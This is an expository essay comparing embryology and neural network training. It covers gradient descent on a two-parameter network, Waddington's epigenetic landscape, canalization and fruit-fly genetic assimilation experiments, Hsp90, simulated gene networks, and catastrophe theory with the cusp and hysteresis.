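# Developmental biology analogies in the study of neural network training

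## What embryology and network training have in common

Developmental biology is the study of how an organism forms from a single cell. An adult human body contains about 30 to 40 trillion cells, all descended from one fertilized egg. Vittadello, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a mathematical framework for modelling cell fate dynamics*, acknowledge that biologists understand only roughly how the right cells come to be in the right places at the right times.

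An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. These numbers start out random, so the network's first outputs are noise. Training then adjusts the numbers little by little. By the end, the network may translate text or recognize faces, and researchers find parts inside it with identifiable functions. No engineer put those parts there, just as nobody assembles an embryo organ by organ. *Embryology of a Language Model* (Wang, Baker and colleagues, 2025) opens with this parallel between a fertilized cell and a randomly initialized network.

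Since the late 1980s, researchers studying neural networks have borrowed ideas from embryology and child psychology, including stages, branching landscapes, critical periods and constraints on form. Whether such an idea explains anything depends on how development and training work and how closely they match.

### How training works

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, list four ingredients of network training. The architecture is the fixed arrangement of simple operations that turns an input into an output. The data are the examples. The task takes the form of a loss, a single number for how badly the network does on those examples. The learning rule changes the network's adjustable numbers, called parameters, to lower the loss. A large modern network has hundreds of billions of parameters.

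The usual rule is gradient descent. The gradient is a list of slopes, one for each parameter, and each slope is the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter alone increased slightly. At every step the rule moves each parameter a short way against its slope:

new parameter = old parameter − learning rate × slope

A network with two parameters is enough to show this. It multiplies its input by a, then multiplies the result by b. If the task is to return the input unchanged, ab should equal 1. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) analysed this system in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, using a loss that here is ½(1 − ab)². Its slope is −b(1 − ab) with respect to a and −a(1 − ab) with respect to b.

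Start at a = 0.2 and b = 0.1, with a learning rate of 0.5. The product is 0.02, which leaves an error of 0.98. The first step raises a by 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.98 = 0.049 and b by 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.98 = 0.098. The second step repeats the sum from the new position, and so on:

| Step | a | b | ab | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 0.020 | 0.480 |
| 1 | 0.249 | 0.198 | 0.049 | 0.452 |
| 2 | 0.343 | 0.316 | 0.109 | 0.397 |
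| 3 | 0.484 | 0.469 | 0.227 | 0.299 |
| 4 | 0.665 | 0.656 | 0.437 | 0.159 |
| 5 | 0.850 | 0.844 | 0.717 | 0.040 |
| 6 | 0.970 | 0.964 | 0.934 | 0.002 |

The loss falls slowly at first and then quickly, although the rule and the learning rate never change. The slope for each parameter contains the other parameter as a factor, so neither changes much while both are small. The set-up doesn't specify the final pair of values, since any two numbers with a product of 1 would have worked.

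In practice, calculating the gradient over all the data at every step would take too much computing power. Stochastic gradient descent instead estimates it from a small random sample, called a minibatch, so each step follows a slightly inaccurate slope. A number called the seed fixes a run's random choices, such as the starting parameters and the order of the data. Researchers can also save copies of the parameters during training, called checkpoints, and study them much as an embryologist studies embryos preserved at successive ages.

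Simon and colleagues stress how open network training is to inspection, because the equations of motion are known and an experimenter can record every parameter and gradient. But Naomi Saphra, who studies the training of language models, told Quanta Magazine in *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025) that companies seldom share intermediate checkpoints, and that outsiders even more rarely get to see several runs of one large model.

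### How an embryo develops

Biologists distinguish what an organism inherits from what it becomes. Genotype now usually means the type of an organism's hereditary material, chiefly DNA, and phenotype means its characteristics, such as size, shape, metabolism and movement. *The Genotype/Phenotype Distinction* (Dietrich and DiMarco, 2026) traces both words to the Danish plant physiologist Wilhelm Johannsen. When Johannsen wrote about beans in 1909, he used phenotype in a statistical sense, for the central value around which a measured trait varied. Development connects genotype to phenotype. The embryologist Conrad Waddington named this whole complex of processes in 1939, and later pictured it as an epigenetic landscape, a surface of branching valleys down which a ball rolls.

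A nerve cell and a white blood cell look so different that biologists once suspected that cells lose genes as they specialize. *Molecular Biology of the Cell* (Alberts, Bray and Lewis, 1994) describes frog experiments that gave evidence against this. Experimenters injected the nucleus of a fully specialized frog cell into an egg without a nucleus, and the egg could grow into a normal tadpole. The specialized cell had therefore kept all the DNA needed to make a tadpole.

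Cells differ in which genes they express, that is, use to make RNA and protein. Some of those proteins, called transcription factors, bind to DNA and raise or lower the rate at which the cell copies particular genes into RNA. Because transcription factors are made from genes, genes regulate one another in a network. Cell differentiation is the process by which cells acquire different, usually lasting patterns of expression. A cell's type then governs how it responds to later signals. For example, a glucocorticoid hormone makes a liver cell produce more of a certain enzyme and a fat cell produce less of it.

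Mitchell and Cheney (2024) argue in *The Genomic Code* that the genome is not a blueprint, for three reasons. Each part of a blueprint corresponds to a part of the building, whereas no stretch of DNA corresponds to a part of the body in that way. A blueprint also doesn't specify how to build the thing. And it leaves little room for variation, yet genetically identical animals raised in effectively identical conditions still turn out different. All three points also apply to the code that sets up a training run. It contains no picture of the finished network, and two runs that differ only in their seeds end with different parameters. The strongest similarity between embryology and network training is that a short specification produces an intricate result only through a process, and reading the specification is a poor substitute for observing that process.

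### Potentials, attractors and saddles

Mathematical models can treat both a developing cell and a network in training as a point moving through a space of possible states. The cell's coordinates are the amounts of its various gene products, and the network's are its parameters. Vittadello and colleagues write the cell's motion as ds/dt = F(s), where s is the state and F describes how the genes regulate one another. The cell's state stops changing where F is zero. Such a state is an attractor if the cell also returns to it after any small disturbance. Many theorists identify cell types with attractors, which would explain why a liver cell stays a liver cell amid constant molecular noise.

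A potential is a function U whose downhill slope gives the motion F at every point, like the height of a hillside under a slow-moving ball. In symbols, F = −∇U, where ∇U is the gradient of U. The attractors are the bottoms of the valleys. But a cell need not have a potential, because dividing cells go through a repeating cycle, and something that only moves downhill cannot return to where it started. Vittadello and colleagues count this among the main limits of landscape models in biology.

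In network training, the loss is a potential by construction. With very small steps and the full data set, gradient descent moves downhill on the loss landscape, the surface formed by plotting loss as height over all possible parameter values. Minibatches add jitter and larger steps can overshoot, but the hillside picture still fits networks more literally than it fits the cells for which biologists drew it. Unlike a low point on the loss landscape, which is a network that does its task well, a low point on a cell's potential is only a state that lasts.

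The two-parameter network also has a saddle at a = 0, b = 0, a point where the slope is zero but the loss falls in some directions and rises in others. Moving away from it with a and b equal lowers the loss, and moving away with a and b opposite raises it. Near this point, with the learning rate used above, each step multiplies the sum a + b by about 1.5 and the difference a − b by about 0.5. A run that starts at a = 0.2, b = −0.2 therefore moves directly toward the saddle, reaching 0.096 and −0.096 after one step. If a + b were even slightly different from zero, the sum would grow with each step and the run would eventually move away from the saddle.

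Two consequences matter for comparisons with development. First, a run that starts very near the saddle leaves it slowly. From a = 0.02, b = 0.01, the first step lowers the loss only from 0.4998 to 0.4995. The loss stays on a long plateau and then improves rapidly, with no change in the rule or the data. Second, both parameters end with the sign that a + b had at the start, and the two possible outcomes compute the same function with different parameter values. In larger linear networks of this kind, the pattern of plateau and rapid improvement can repeat. *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions* (2026) describes training that starts near one saddle, escapes after a while, and then gets stuck near another, learning further strong patterns in the data as it goes.

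The word "attractor" fits less well. The small network's solutions form the curve ab = 1, and if the network is nudged along that curve, no slope in the loss pushes it back. The attractor is therefore the whole curve rather than any single point on it. Saxe and colleagues show that a² − b² stays constant in the limit of small steps, so the starting point determines which solution the run reaches. Directions in which the loss stays flat are an instance of degeneracy, and they have no counterpart in the usual picture of a cell type as the bottom of its own valley.

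### Evolution, development and learning

A training run might resemble any of three biological processes. Evolution changes populations over many generations through inheritance and selection. Development forms one organism within one lifetime. Its results end with that organism's death and do not alter the genome it passes on, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's earlier entry on *The Genotype/Phenotype Distinction*. Learning changes an organism through its experience.

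Among biological analogies for network training, Saphra prefers evolution. In *Interpretability Creationism*, a 2023 essay for The Gradient, Saphra argued that a structure found in a finished network may be vestigial, like the human tailbone, and that only its history can show whether it is. In some image classifiers, for example, single units respond strongly to one class of picture, such as cats. Performance improved when experimenters prevented these units from forming during training, even though the units look essential. The argument for studying a network's history is sound, but it does not depend on the comparison with evolution. A single training run has no population and no selection among offspring, and Saphra grants that gradient descent is not literally evolution.

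*The curious case of developmental BERTology* (2020) compares evolution to the choice of architecture and, largely, of starting values, and training to nurture, the shaping of a nervous system by experience. *Nothing makes sense in deep learning, except in the light of evolution* (2022) counts as development everything that happens downstream of an algorithm's written description, including training. Mitchell and Cheney instead compare evolution to the learning algorithm. In their analogy, the genome is the compressed code that evolution produces, and the embryo decodes it. Development then resembles using a trained network to produce an image, and training corresponds to millions of years of selection. They also note that the analogy is imperfect because an embryo has to build its decoder as it develops.

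Embryos and networks differ in where their information comes from. An embryo draws heavily on an inherited genome and on the chemistry and physics of its cells, and nothing measures its distance from a finished animal and corrects each gene accordingly. A network gets most of its structure from data, through a process that measures its error and adjusts each weight to reduce it. Training is therefore closer to learning in what drives it, but closer to development in that it starts without working parts and ends with them. This makes it safer to apply a result about embryos to networks when the result depends on the order in which parts form than when it depends on heredity.

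### How to judge a borrowed idea

In the 1960s, the philosopher of science Mary Hesse divided analogies into three parts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* illustrates them by comparing gas molecules to billiard balls. The positive analogy contains the features known to be shared, such as mass. The negative analogy contains the features known to differ, such as colour, which balls have and molecules do not. New hypotheses come from the neutral analogy, which contains the features not yet known to be shared or not, such as whether molecules present the same sort of target to one another in collisions.

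Hesse also set conditions for arguing from one system to another, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) reviews. The two systems must have observable similarities, the features in question must be causally connected in the familiar system, and the known differences must not include anything essential to that causal connection. Physicists once reasoned fruitfully about heat as a fluid, but on Hesse's view the analogy became unacceptable when they found that heat, unlike a fluid, is not conserved. The philosopher Paul Bartha finds these conditions too strict. Benjamin Franklin predicted in 1749 that metal points would attract lightning because lightning shared twelve properties with laboratory electricity, although he had no known causal link between those properties and the attraction. Bartha requires only that the known similarities be clearly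 connected to the feature being inferred in the familiar system, and that no critical difference break that connection in the new one.

Waddington remarked that a disturbance early in development may cause more and more far-reaching abnormalities later. This happens in the embryo because later processes build on earlier ones. The inference to networks holds only so far as later-forming parts of a network also build on earlier ones, and it fails where gradient descent can freely rework the early parts. In Saphra's experience, small early events can send a network into a state from which it never recovers, but at other times an early event that ought to matter does not. This item therefore stays in the neutral analogy, though an experiment can move it to the positive or negative analogy.

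Nervous systems grow by organizing themselves, whereas engineers design the architecture of most artificial networks. In *Towards Self-Assembling Artificial Neural Networks through Neural Developmental Programs*, Najarro, Sudhakaran and Risi (2023) try to close this gap by building networks that grow under the guidance of a second network.

An analogy can also lead a field to look for the wrong thing. Some nineteenth-century physicists thought of atoms as tuning forks and searched the light that atoms emit for the frequency patterns of a vibrating body. Quantum theory later gave a different explanation. Researchers who borrow an idea from embryology therefore need to show what in the network corresponds to what in the embryo, and what measurement or prediction the analogy gives them that they would otherwise have lacked.

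In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang and colleagues studied a small language model with 3 million parameters. They treated each token (a word or fragment of text), together with the text before it, as a cell. In place of a gene expression profile, they used 16 numbers, one for each of the model's attention heads, which pass information between positions in a text. Each number, called a susceptibility, measures how closely the model's error on that token is tied to small variations in that head. They then used a technique that embryologists apply to gene expression to plot the tokens on a plane at four checkpoints. Spaces and line breaks split off from the main body during training, a structure nobody had noticed in this model before, and the overall shape was much the same in all four random seeds they tried.

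Embryology deserves only part of the credit for this measurement and finding. The susceptibilities come from statistical physics, and the practice of plotting such profiles over time comes from biology. The mapping is also weak on ancestry, which matters to embryologists because it helps explain why cells in an embryo differ. Tokens do not descend from one another as those cells do.

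## Waddington's landscape and canalized development, from 1939

Conrad Waddington (1905–1975) used the epigenetic landscape to try to explain two facts about embryos. The first is that tissues come in distinct kinds, so a cell normally becomes a muscle cell or a nerve cell, not something in between. Casey, Stumpf and MacArthur (2019) point out in *Theory of cell fate* that humans have about 20,000 genes. Even if each gene could only be on or off, a cell would have about 2^20,000 possible states, yet biologists traditionally counted only 200 to 300 human cell types.

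The other fact is that embryos usually turn out normal. Polikoff, in *C. H. Waddington and modern evolutionary theory*, writes that Waddington differed from most evolutionary theorists of the time partly in holding that development tends toward definite end states even when genes or surroundings are somewhat abnormal. Nanjundiah (2010), in *C H Waddington, Canalisation and Genetic Assimilation*, recounts that many biologists thought members of a species look alike because they have nearly the same genes, until the geneticist Theodosius Dobzhansky and others found a great deal of genetic variation in wild populations. Something in development therefore had to be keeping that variation from showing.

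### The two drawings

Waddington first described the landscape in his 1939 book *An Introduction to Modern Genetics*, according to *A deterministic map of Waddington's epigenetic landscape for cell fate specification* (Bhattacharya, Zhang and Andersen, 2011). *Compelled by the Diagram* (Allen, 2015) dates his several illustrations of it to between 1940 and about 1960. In an early description that Casey and colleagues quote, development follows the bottom of a valley, and the genes together correspond to "the geological structure which moulds the form of the valley".

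Waddington (1957), in *The strategy of the genes*, published the familiar drawing of a ball at the top of a sloping surface, on which one valley divides and its branches divide again. The ball's descent represents the passage of time. Cell types are distinct because the ball can end in one valley or another but cannot rest on the ridge between them. Development can recover from a small push because the ball moves only partway up the valley's side and rolls back, whereas a harder push sends it over the ridge. The valleys also grow steeper as development goes on, according to a summary quoted in *Developmental Ecological Psychology meets organicist biology* (Read and Szokolszky, 2025), so a push that would redirect an early embryo may have no lasting effect on a later one. Waddington called such a valley a chreode, from Greek words for "necessary" and "path".

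The second drawing shows the landscape from underneath. Pegs in the ground represent genes, and a web of ropes runs from the pegs to the surface and pulls it into shape. Many ropes act on each part of the surface, so removing one peg may hardly alter a valley. In *Conrad Waddington and the origin of epigenetics*, the physiologist Denis Noble describes finding something similar in the heart. When he blocked protein mechanisms that normally produce much of the pacemaker's rhythm, the rhythm changed very little because other mechanisms compensated.

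In Waddington's drawing, the genes are pegs that shape the surface. The shape of a loss landscape is fixed by the data, the architecture and the task, and the parameters give the position on it. So although people often compare parameters to genes, the counterpart of the genes is the set-up of the training run.

Bhattacharya and colleagues quote Waddington's warning that the landscape was only a "rough and ready picture" that "cannot be interpreted rigorously". Neither drawing gives units for height or distance, so nobody could use it to calculate how large a disturbance an embryo would withstand. Such calculations became possible only with the formal landscapes that mathematicians and biologists built from the 1960s on.

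Readers also disagree about what the ball stands for. Bhattacharya and colleagues, Casey and colleagues, and the library of the University of Edinburgh, where Waddington worked, take it to be a single cell. Mani, in *On phenotypic variation and Waddington's Landscape*, attributes this reading to Francis Crick and argues that Waddington meant the whole embryo. The summary in Read and Szokolszky refers to the embryo's parts, which is somewhere between the two readings.

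The ball in Waddington's landscape can represent a single cell, in which case an embryo needs many balls and a fork separates cell types such as muscle and nerve. Mani instead reads the ball as a whole embryo, so a fork separates body forms, such as a fly with normal wings and a fly with broken wing veins. This reading suits Waddington's best-known experiments, which compared body forms. It also suits a training run, in which all the parameters together make up one moving point.

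### Canalization and homeorhesis

In 1942 Waddington introduced the word canalization for the tendency of development to reach the same result despite variation in genes or conditions. Part of his evidence was that wild animals vary less in appearance than most mutant strains, according to a passage from the 1942 paper quoted in *Waddington's canalization revisited* (Siegal and Bergman, 2002). If a mutation only swapped one form for another, mutants should be as uniform as wild animals. The mutants' greater variability suggests that mutations also weaken some buffering process.

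The buffering has limits. The gene *Fgf8* helps to form the face, and facial shape stays normal as long as the gene's activity is above about 40% of its usual level, but changes below that. A claim of canalization therefore has to specify the trait, the disturbance and how large the disturbance is.

When a developing embryo recovers from a disturbance, it returns to its normal path of development rather than to its earlier state, because by then it should have moved on. Waddington called this homeorhesis, in contrast to homeostasis, the return to a fixed state. Let x(t) be the disturbed embryo's state at time t and x*(t) the state on the normal path. Homeorhesis means that the distance between x(t) and x*(t) shrinks over time, although x*(t) itself keeps changing. If the distance halves each day, an embryo that starts 8 units off course is 1 unit off after three days, and three days further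 along in its development.

The two-parameter network passes this test only in part. A nudge during training can change the final values of a and b, but their product still reaches 1, so in biological terms only the function is canalized.

Pélabon (2010) distinguishes three kinds of robustness. Genetic canalization buffers development against differences in genes, environmental canalization against differences in conditions, and developmental stability against random events within one individual's development. Comparing two training runs that differ only in their seeds comes closest to testing developmental stability, because the runs have the same design and data.

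Environmental canalization is fairly easy to explain by natural selection, since animals meet changing conditions all the time. Genetic canalization is harder to explain, as *Why and how genetic canalization evolves in gene regulatory networks* points out. Waddington credited stabilizing selection, which favours individuals near an intermediate optimum. But strong stabilizing selection also removes genetic variation from a population, leaving little to buffer. Siegal and Bergman review a 1997 model in which, for this reason, genetic canalization rose with the strength of selection only up to a point. They also review work on folded RNA molecules in which robustness to mutation arose as a by-product of robustness to the environment.

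### Genetic assimilation in fruit flies

If canalization hides genetic variation, a strong enough disturbance should expose it, and a breeder could then select for it. Waddington (1953), in *Genetic Assimilation of an Acquired Character*, tested this on a wild Edinburgh strain of the fruit fly. He kept pupae at 40 °C for four hours, about a day after they formed. In about a third of the adults, the posterior crossvein, a short vein that runs across the wing, had a gap or was missing. No such "crossveinless" flies appeared without the heat. Geneticists call an environmentally caused imitation of a mutant a phenocopy.

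Waddington then bred two lines, one only from crossveinless flies and one only from flies that kept normal wings, and heated the pupae of both in every generation. The table gives the percentage of heated flies that were crossveinless:

| Generation | Selected for crossveinless wings | Selected for normal wings |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 33.8 | 33.8 |
| 3 | 22.6 | 15.7 |
| 5 | 62.2 | 34.1 |
| 10 | 70.7 | 23.5 |
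| 16 | 84.9 | 6.7 |
| 20 | 97.6 | 22.6 |
| 23 | 96.7 | 13.6 |

Selection accounts for only some of these changes. The percentages in both lines jumped at generation 5, when Waddington began to heat only pupae aged 21 to 23 hours, the most sensitive age. He could not readily explain the later rebound in the line selected for normal wings. Still, the gap between the lines widened to more than 70 percentage points.

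In each generation Waddington also examined unheated flies from the line selected for crossveinless wings. None was crossveinless until generation 14, when a few appeared, and by generation 16 they made up 1–2%. Waddington bred from these flies without heat and obtained four lines in which 67% to 95% were crossveinless at 25 °C. At 18 °C the figure was 99% or 100%, even though the trait had first appeared in response to heat. Waddington called the process genetic assimilation, meaning that a trait that at first needs an environmental trigger comes to develop without it.

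In a second experiment, published in 1956, Waddington exposed fly embryos to ether vapour. Some survivors developed a bithorax form, in which the halteres, small balancing organs behind the wings, resembled a second pair of wings. After repeated selection, the form appeared in untreated flies within fewer than 30 generations according to *Inheritance of Acquired Traits in Insects and Other Animals*, or about 15 according to Nanjundiah. Geneticists repeated the selection in 1996 with ten-minute exposures about three hours after egg-laying, and the share of treated flies with the bithorax form rose from 13% to 45% in eight generations. The frequencies of variants of *Ubx*, a gene that helps give the segment that bears the halteres its identity, changed along with the frequency of the form.

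### Competing explanations

Waddington explained assimilation by selection on genes already in the population, although it looks like the inheritance of acquired characteristics, the idea usually associated with Jean-Baptiste Lamarck. The flies responded to selection at once, too soon for new mutations to have spread, and many genes contributed to the result. Waddington added in 1957 that attempts with inbred lines, which have little genetic variation, had failed. In a version of the experiment that Nanjundiah describes, which gives more direct evidence, Waddington tested the effect of the shock on some members of each family but bred only from their untreated siblings. The trait still became assimilated, although no fly in the line of descent had experienced the shock. Noble accepts that the genes were already present but thinks Waddington deserves the label Lamarckian anyway, so the disagreement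 is mostly about the word.

A more serious question is whether assimilation needs canalization. *Evolution of genetic assimilation* illustrates a simpler account, in which a fly is crossveinless if its level of some factor exceeds a threshold. Heat lowers the threshold, and selection raises the average level until some flies exceed the threshold even without heat.

Waddington's numbers fit this account reasonably well. Suppose the factor follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. At the start, 33.8% of the heated flies were crossveinless, so the lowered threshold must be about 0.42. In generation 16, 84.9% were crossveinless, so the mean must have risen to about 1.45. If the normal threshold is 3.7, only about one unheated fly in 9,000 exceeds it at the start, and 1.2% do in generation 16, close to the 1–2% Waddington saw. The value of 3.7 is chosen to fit, and the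 calculation ignores the change in the age of the pupae. But the calculation includes no valleys or buffering, so the rise in unheated crossveinless flies is not by itself evidence for either.

Waddington's account also predicted that selection would stabilize the new form as well as make it common, but the evidence for this is weak. Even in the four lines with the most crossveinless flies, the defect ranged from a small gap to a missing vein, and its frequency still depended on temperature. Waddington had also suggested that some genes might define the new pathway while others, perhaps only one, switched development into it, but he found no clear separation between the two groups.

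Sabarís, Schuettengruber and colleagues (2025), in *A mechanistic basis for genetic assimilation in natural fly populations*, repeated the procedure with a different trait, extra wing veins. They sequenced the flies' DNA to test whether heat creates the necessary mutations by mobilizing transposable elements, stretches of DNA that can move within the genome. Selection had favoured variants that were present from the start, including an old insertion in a gene called *Cad96Ca*, and no new insertion became common in the assimilated flies. A genetically mixed population assimilated the trait, as did one of four inbred lines. Another inbred line, with only about a quarter of the successful line's genetic variation, never did. The remaining two died out after three generations of heat.

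Sabarís and colleagues also produced flies with extra veins by selection without heat, so normal development was not hiding all of the relevant variation in this trait. Heat made the variation easier to see and influenced which variants selection favoured, but assimilation did not depend on it.

### Hsp90 and simulated gene networks

In 1998 Suzanne Rutherford and Susan Lindquist proposed the protein Hsp90 as one mechanism by which development might hide genetic variation. Hsp90 helps to stabilize other proteins, including many that carry signals during development. Flies with one defective copy of its gene showed many different abnormalities, which they could pass on to their offspring. Rutherford and Lindquist concluded that Hsp90 normally buffers genetic variation and that extreme conditions overwhelm it, exposing the variation to selection.

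Later work complicated this conclusion by showing that Hsp90 also helps cells make small RNAs that keep transposable elements inactive in the tissue that forms eggs and sperm, so a shortage of Hsp90 may create new mutations as well as reveal old ones. Sabarís and colleagues found lower activity of *Hsp83*, the fly gene for Hsp90, in the inbred line that assimilated extra veins. A defective copy of the gene was enough to produce extra veins. These results support a role for Hsp90 in keeping wing veins normal, but they don't show how much variation it hides in general.

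Siegal and Bergman asked whether robustness needs a special mechanism or a history of selection for one form. They simulated populations of 500 individuals, each a network of ten genes that regulate one another. At every step of development, the activity of gene i became

sᵢ(t + 1) = f(Σⱼ wᵢⱼ sⱼ(t))

where wᵢⱼ is the effect of gene j on gene i and f is a steep S-shaped function that pushes each activity toward −1 (off) or +1 (on). The weights w are the genotype, and the pattern on which the activities settle is the phenotype. A recurrent neural network, one that feeds its output back in as input, has the same form. The difference is that in this simulation the weights changed by mutation and mating, not by gradient descent.

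A mutation in a two-gene network can have no effect or be fatal. If each gene activates the other with a weight of 1 and both start on, they stay on. If one weight drops to 0.4, the affected gene's input is still positive, so both genes still stay on. If that weight becomes −0.4 instead, the pair cycles through all four combinations of on and off and never settles. In the simulation, individuals died if their networks had not settled within 100 steps.

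Siegal and Bergman measured how far a single random mutation moved the final pattern over 400 generations of evolution. When they selected for a particular pattern, sensitivity to mutation fell quickly, as Waddington would have expected. It also fell when they required only that the network settle, whatever the pattern. Networks with more densely connected genes became more robust. Among networks with 75% of the possible connections, the share of mutations that left development stable rose from 73% to 95%.

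This removed selection for a particular form, but the simulation still selected for stability by discarding every network that failed to settle. It also treated steady oscillation as failure, although real cells depend on oscillations. Siegal and Bergman grant that in nature it is hard to find a case where development must be stable but its outcome doesn't matter. They argue that the demand for stability may produce much of the canalization even where selection for form is also present, and that biologists should not credit stabilizing selection without direct evidence.

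Biologists still disagree about why canalization is so common. *Canalization as a stabilizing principle of gene regulatory networks* lists three explanations, any or all of which may be true. Robust individuals may survive better, hidden variation may help populations adapt when conditions change, or the chemistry of gene regulation may produce robustness whether or not selection favours it. Siegal and Bergman's result is the easiest of these ideas to apply to neural networks, because it needs only a filter that removes unstable systems. Engineers apply such a filter whenever they abandon architectures and learning rates that make training diverge. Experiments are needed to test whether this filter also makes the surviving designs give similar results across random seeds.

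## Catastrophe theory and the mathematics of cell fate, from the 1960s

In the 1960s the French mathematician René Thom, drawing on Waddington's work, began to study how the valleys of a landscape form and disappear. He considered systems that always settle at a low point of some potential, and wanted to classify the ways their resting states can appear, merge and vanish as conditions slowly change. The resulting book, *Stabilité structurelle et morphogenèse*, came out in 1972. The mathematician Christopher Zeeman named the theory catastrophe theory. A catastrophe in this sense is a sudden jump, not necessarily harmful, in response to a gradual change.

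The theory separates state variables, such as the amounts of a cell's gene products, from control parameters, such as the dose of a signal, which change more slowly. A bifurcation is a change in the number or stability of the resting states as a control parameter varies. In the simplest kind, the fold, an attractor meets a saddle and both disappear. With one state variable, the saddle is the top of a ridge. For example, the potential V(x) = x³/3 − cx has slope x² − c. When c = 0.04, the bottom of the valley is at x = 0.2 and the top of the ridge is at x = −0.2. Lowering c to 0.01 moves them to 0.1 and −0.1. They merge at c = 0, and when c is negative the system has no resting state.

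Hassler Whitney had already described the fold and the next simplest case, the cusp, in 1955 (Rosser, 2003, *The Rise and Fall of Catastrophe Theory Applications in Economics*). Thom's theorem gives seven types of catastrophe for systems with up to four control parameters, eleven for systems with five, and infinitely many for systems with more than five.

The number of state variables hardly matters, because near a bifurcation a suitable change of coordinates leaves only one or two whose behavior changes qualitatively, while the others return to rest. A cell with thousands of gene products could therefore respond to two signals in only a few basic ways. But Rand, Raju and colleagues (2021) point out in *Geometry of Gene Regulatory Dynamics* that the theorem assumes the system follows the slope of a potential exactly, and that it describes only what happens close to the bifurcation.

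### The cusp and hysteresis

The cusp has one state variable, x, and two control parameters, a and b:

V(x) = x⁴/4 − ax²/2 − bx

The system rests where the slope of V is zero:

x³ − ax − b = 0

Depending on a and b, this equation usually has either one solution, a single valley, or three, two valleys with a ridge between them. The number changes when the bottom of a valley merges with the top of the ridge. At that point the curvature of V, 3x² − a, is zero as well, so x = ±√(a/3). Putting this back into the equation gives b = ∓(2a/3)√(a/3), and squaring both sides gives the fold lines:

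4a³ = 27b²

On a graph of a against b, these lines meet in a sharp point, the cusp, at a = 0, b = 0. There are two valleys for values of a and b between the lines, and one for values outside them.

With a = 3, the fold lines lie at b = −2 and b = 2. The table follows the state as b slowly rises from −3 to 3 and then falls again:

| b | x while b rises | x while b falls |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | −2.10 | −2.10 |
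| −2 | −2.00 | 1.00, then jumps to −2.00 |
| −1 | −1.88 | 1.53 |
| 0 | −1.73 | 1.73 |
| 1 | −1.53 | 1.88 |
| 2 | −1.00, then jumps to 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 2.10 | 2.10 |

When b rises past 2, the left-hand valley vanishes and the state jumps from −1 to 2. Lowering b to 1.9 does not undo the jump, because the right-hand valley is still there. The state jumps back only when b falls past −2. This dependence on the history of the control parameter, as well as on its present value, is called hysteresis. At b = 0, for example, x can be −1.73 or 1.73.

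The calculation assumes that the state stays in its valley until the valley vanishes, but random disturbances can push it out sooner. For a state in the left-hand valley, the ridge is 2.25 units above the valley floor at b = 0, about 0.78 at b = 1, and zero at b = 2. A noisy system may therefore jump early and show less hysteresis.

If a is negative, there are no fold lines to cross. With a = −3, raising b from −4 to 4 moves x smoothly from −1 to 1. A system can also move from the left-hand valley to the right-hand one without a jump if a falls below zero, b rises, and a then rises again. In *Dynamical landscapes of cell fate decisions* (2022), Sáez, Briscoe and Rand conclude that the same type of genetic switch could produce abrupt changes in one setting and smooth ones in another.

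Waddington's forking valley corresponds to a special path through the cusp. If b stays at exactly 0 while a rises through zero, the single valley at x = 0 splits into two, at √a and −√a. Mathematicians call this a pitchfork bifurcation, and it depends on perfect symmetry. With b = 0.1, the original valley drifts to the right, and a second valley appears some distance away when a reaches about 0.41. According to Verd, Crombach and Jaeger (2014), in *Classification of transient behaviours in a time-dependent toggle switch model*, many developmental decisions involve valleys that disappear rather than branch. One example is vulva formation in the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*.

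A sudden change is weak evidence of a bifurcation. The two-parameter network described earlier also improved suddenly, but it was moving away from a saddle on a fixed surface, whereas in a fold bifurcation the surface changes. Hysteresis is better evidence, and psychologists later looked for it in children's data. Testing a network for hysteresis would require raising and lowering a control parameter, and it isn't obvious that training has one.

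### Zeeman's applications and the backlash

Zeeman's *Catastrophe Theory* (1976), written for Scientific American, explains the theory with a home-made machine. Two rubber bands are attached near the edge of a cardboard disk that turns on a pivot. One band's free end is fixed to a board, and the experimenter moves the other by hand. The disk turns to reduce the tension. Usually it moves smoothly, but when the hand crosses certain lines it swings suddenly to the other side. If the hand goes back the same way, the disk swings back when the hand is at a different point. The lines form a diamond with a cusp at each corner.

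Zeeman then applied the cusp to aggression in dogs. The control parameters were rage, judged by how far the mouth is open, and fear, judged by how far the ears are flattened. The state variable was behaviour, on a scale from retreat to attack. In the notation above, b is roughly rage minus fear, and a increases as both increase. An enraged dog that becomes more frightened keeps attacking for a while and then suddenly flees. A frightened dog that becomes angrier cowers for a while and then suddenly attacks. Zeeman extended the idea to territorial fish, human arguments and self-pity, and had already used it in 1974 to model stock-market crashes.

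The machine's potential is the energy stored in its rubber bands, which can be derived from physics. Nobody had derived a potential for a dog's behavior. Zeeman inferred the shape of the surface from the observation that a dog both angry and afraid will attack or flee but seldom stay neutral. That observation therefore could not also count as a successful prediction of the model.

In *Nature* in 1977, Raphael Zahler and Hector Sussmann criticized such applications for faulty reasoning, far-fetched assumptions and exaggerated claims. In *A critique of applied catastrophe theory in the behavioral sciences*, Sussmann and Zahler (1978) examined a model of war by Isnard and Zeeman and argued that the catastrophes in many such models only restate that discontinuities exist.

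This is a fair objection to a model that reproduces only the jump that inspired it, but some of Zeeman's models also made testable predictions. In the fish model, a fish fleeing home from a larger rival turns to fight when it gets close enough to its nest. A fish chasing the same rival away from the nest gives up at some distance. Hysteresis implies that the fish gives up farther from the nest than where it turns to fight. An observer could test this by measuring the two distances.

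Rosser accepts that catastrophe theory's promoters exaggerated and that some applications were inappropriate, but argues that the reaction went too far. One economist used the theory in a 2003 paper without naming it. Mathematicians had been less enthusiastic, and their opinion of it fell less. The theorem itself was never in doubt, and it remained useful wherever scientists knew the potential, as in the study of how curved surfaces focus light. To apply it to cells, biologists needed measurable control parameters and a reason to think a landscape existed.

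### When a cell has a landscape

Biologists returned to these ideas because their gene network models had become too large. Raju and Siggia (2023), in *A geometrical perspective on development*, note that these models have more parameters than the data can determine. Even an elementary step in development may involve ten genes, and nobody has measured most of their interactions. A geometric model leaves out the genes and keeps only the attractors, the saddles and the routes between them. It has far fewer parameters to fit, but its coordinates no longer correspond to particular genes.

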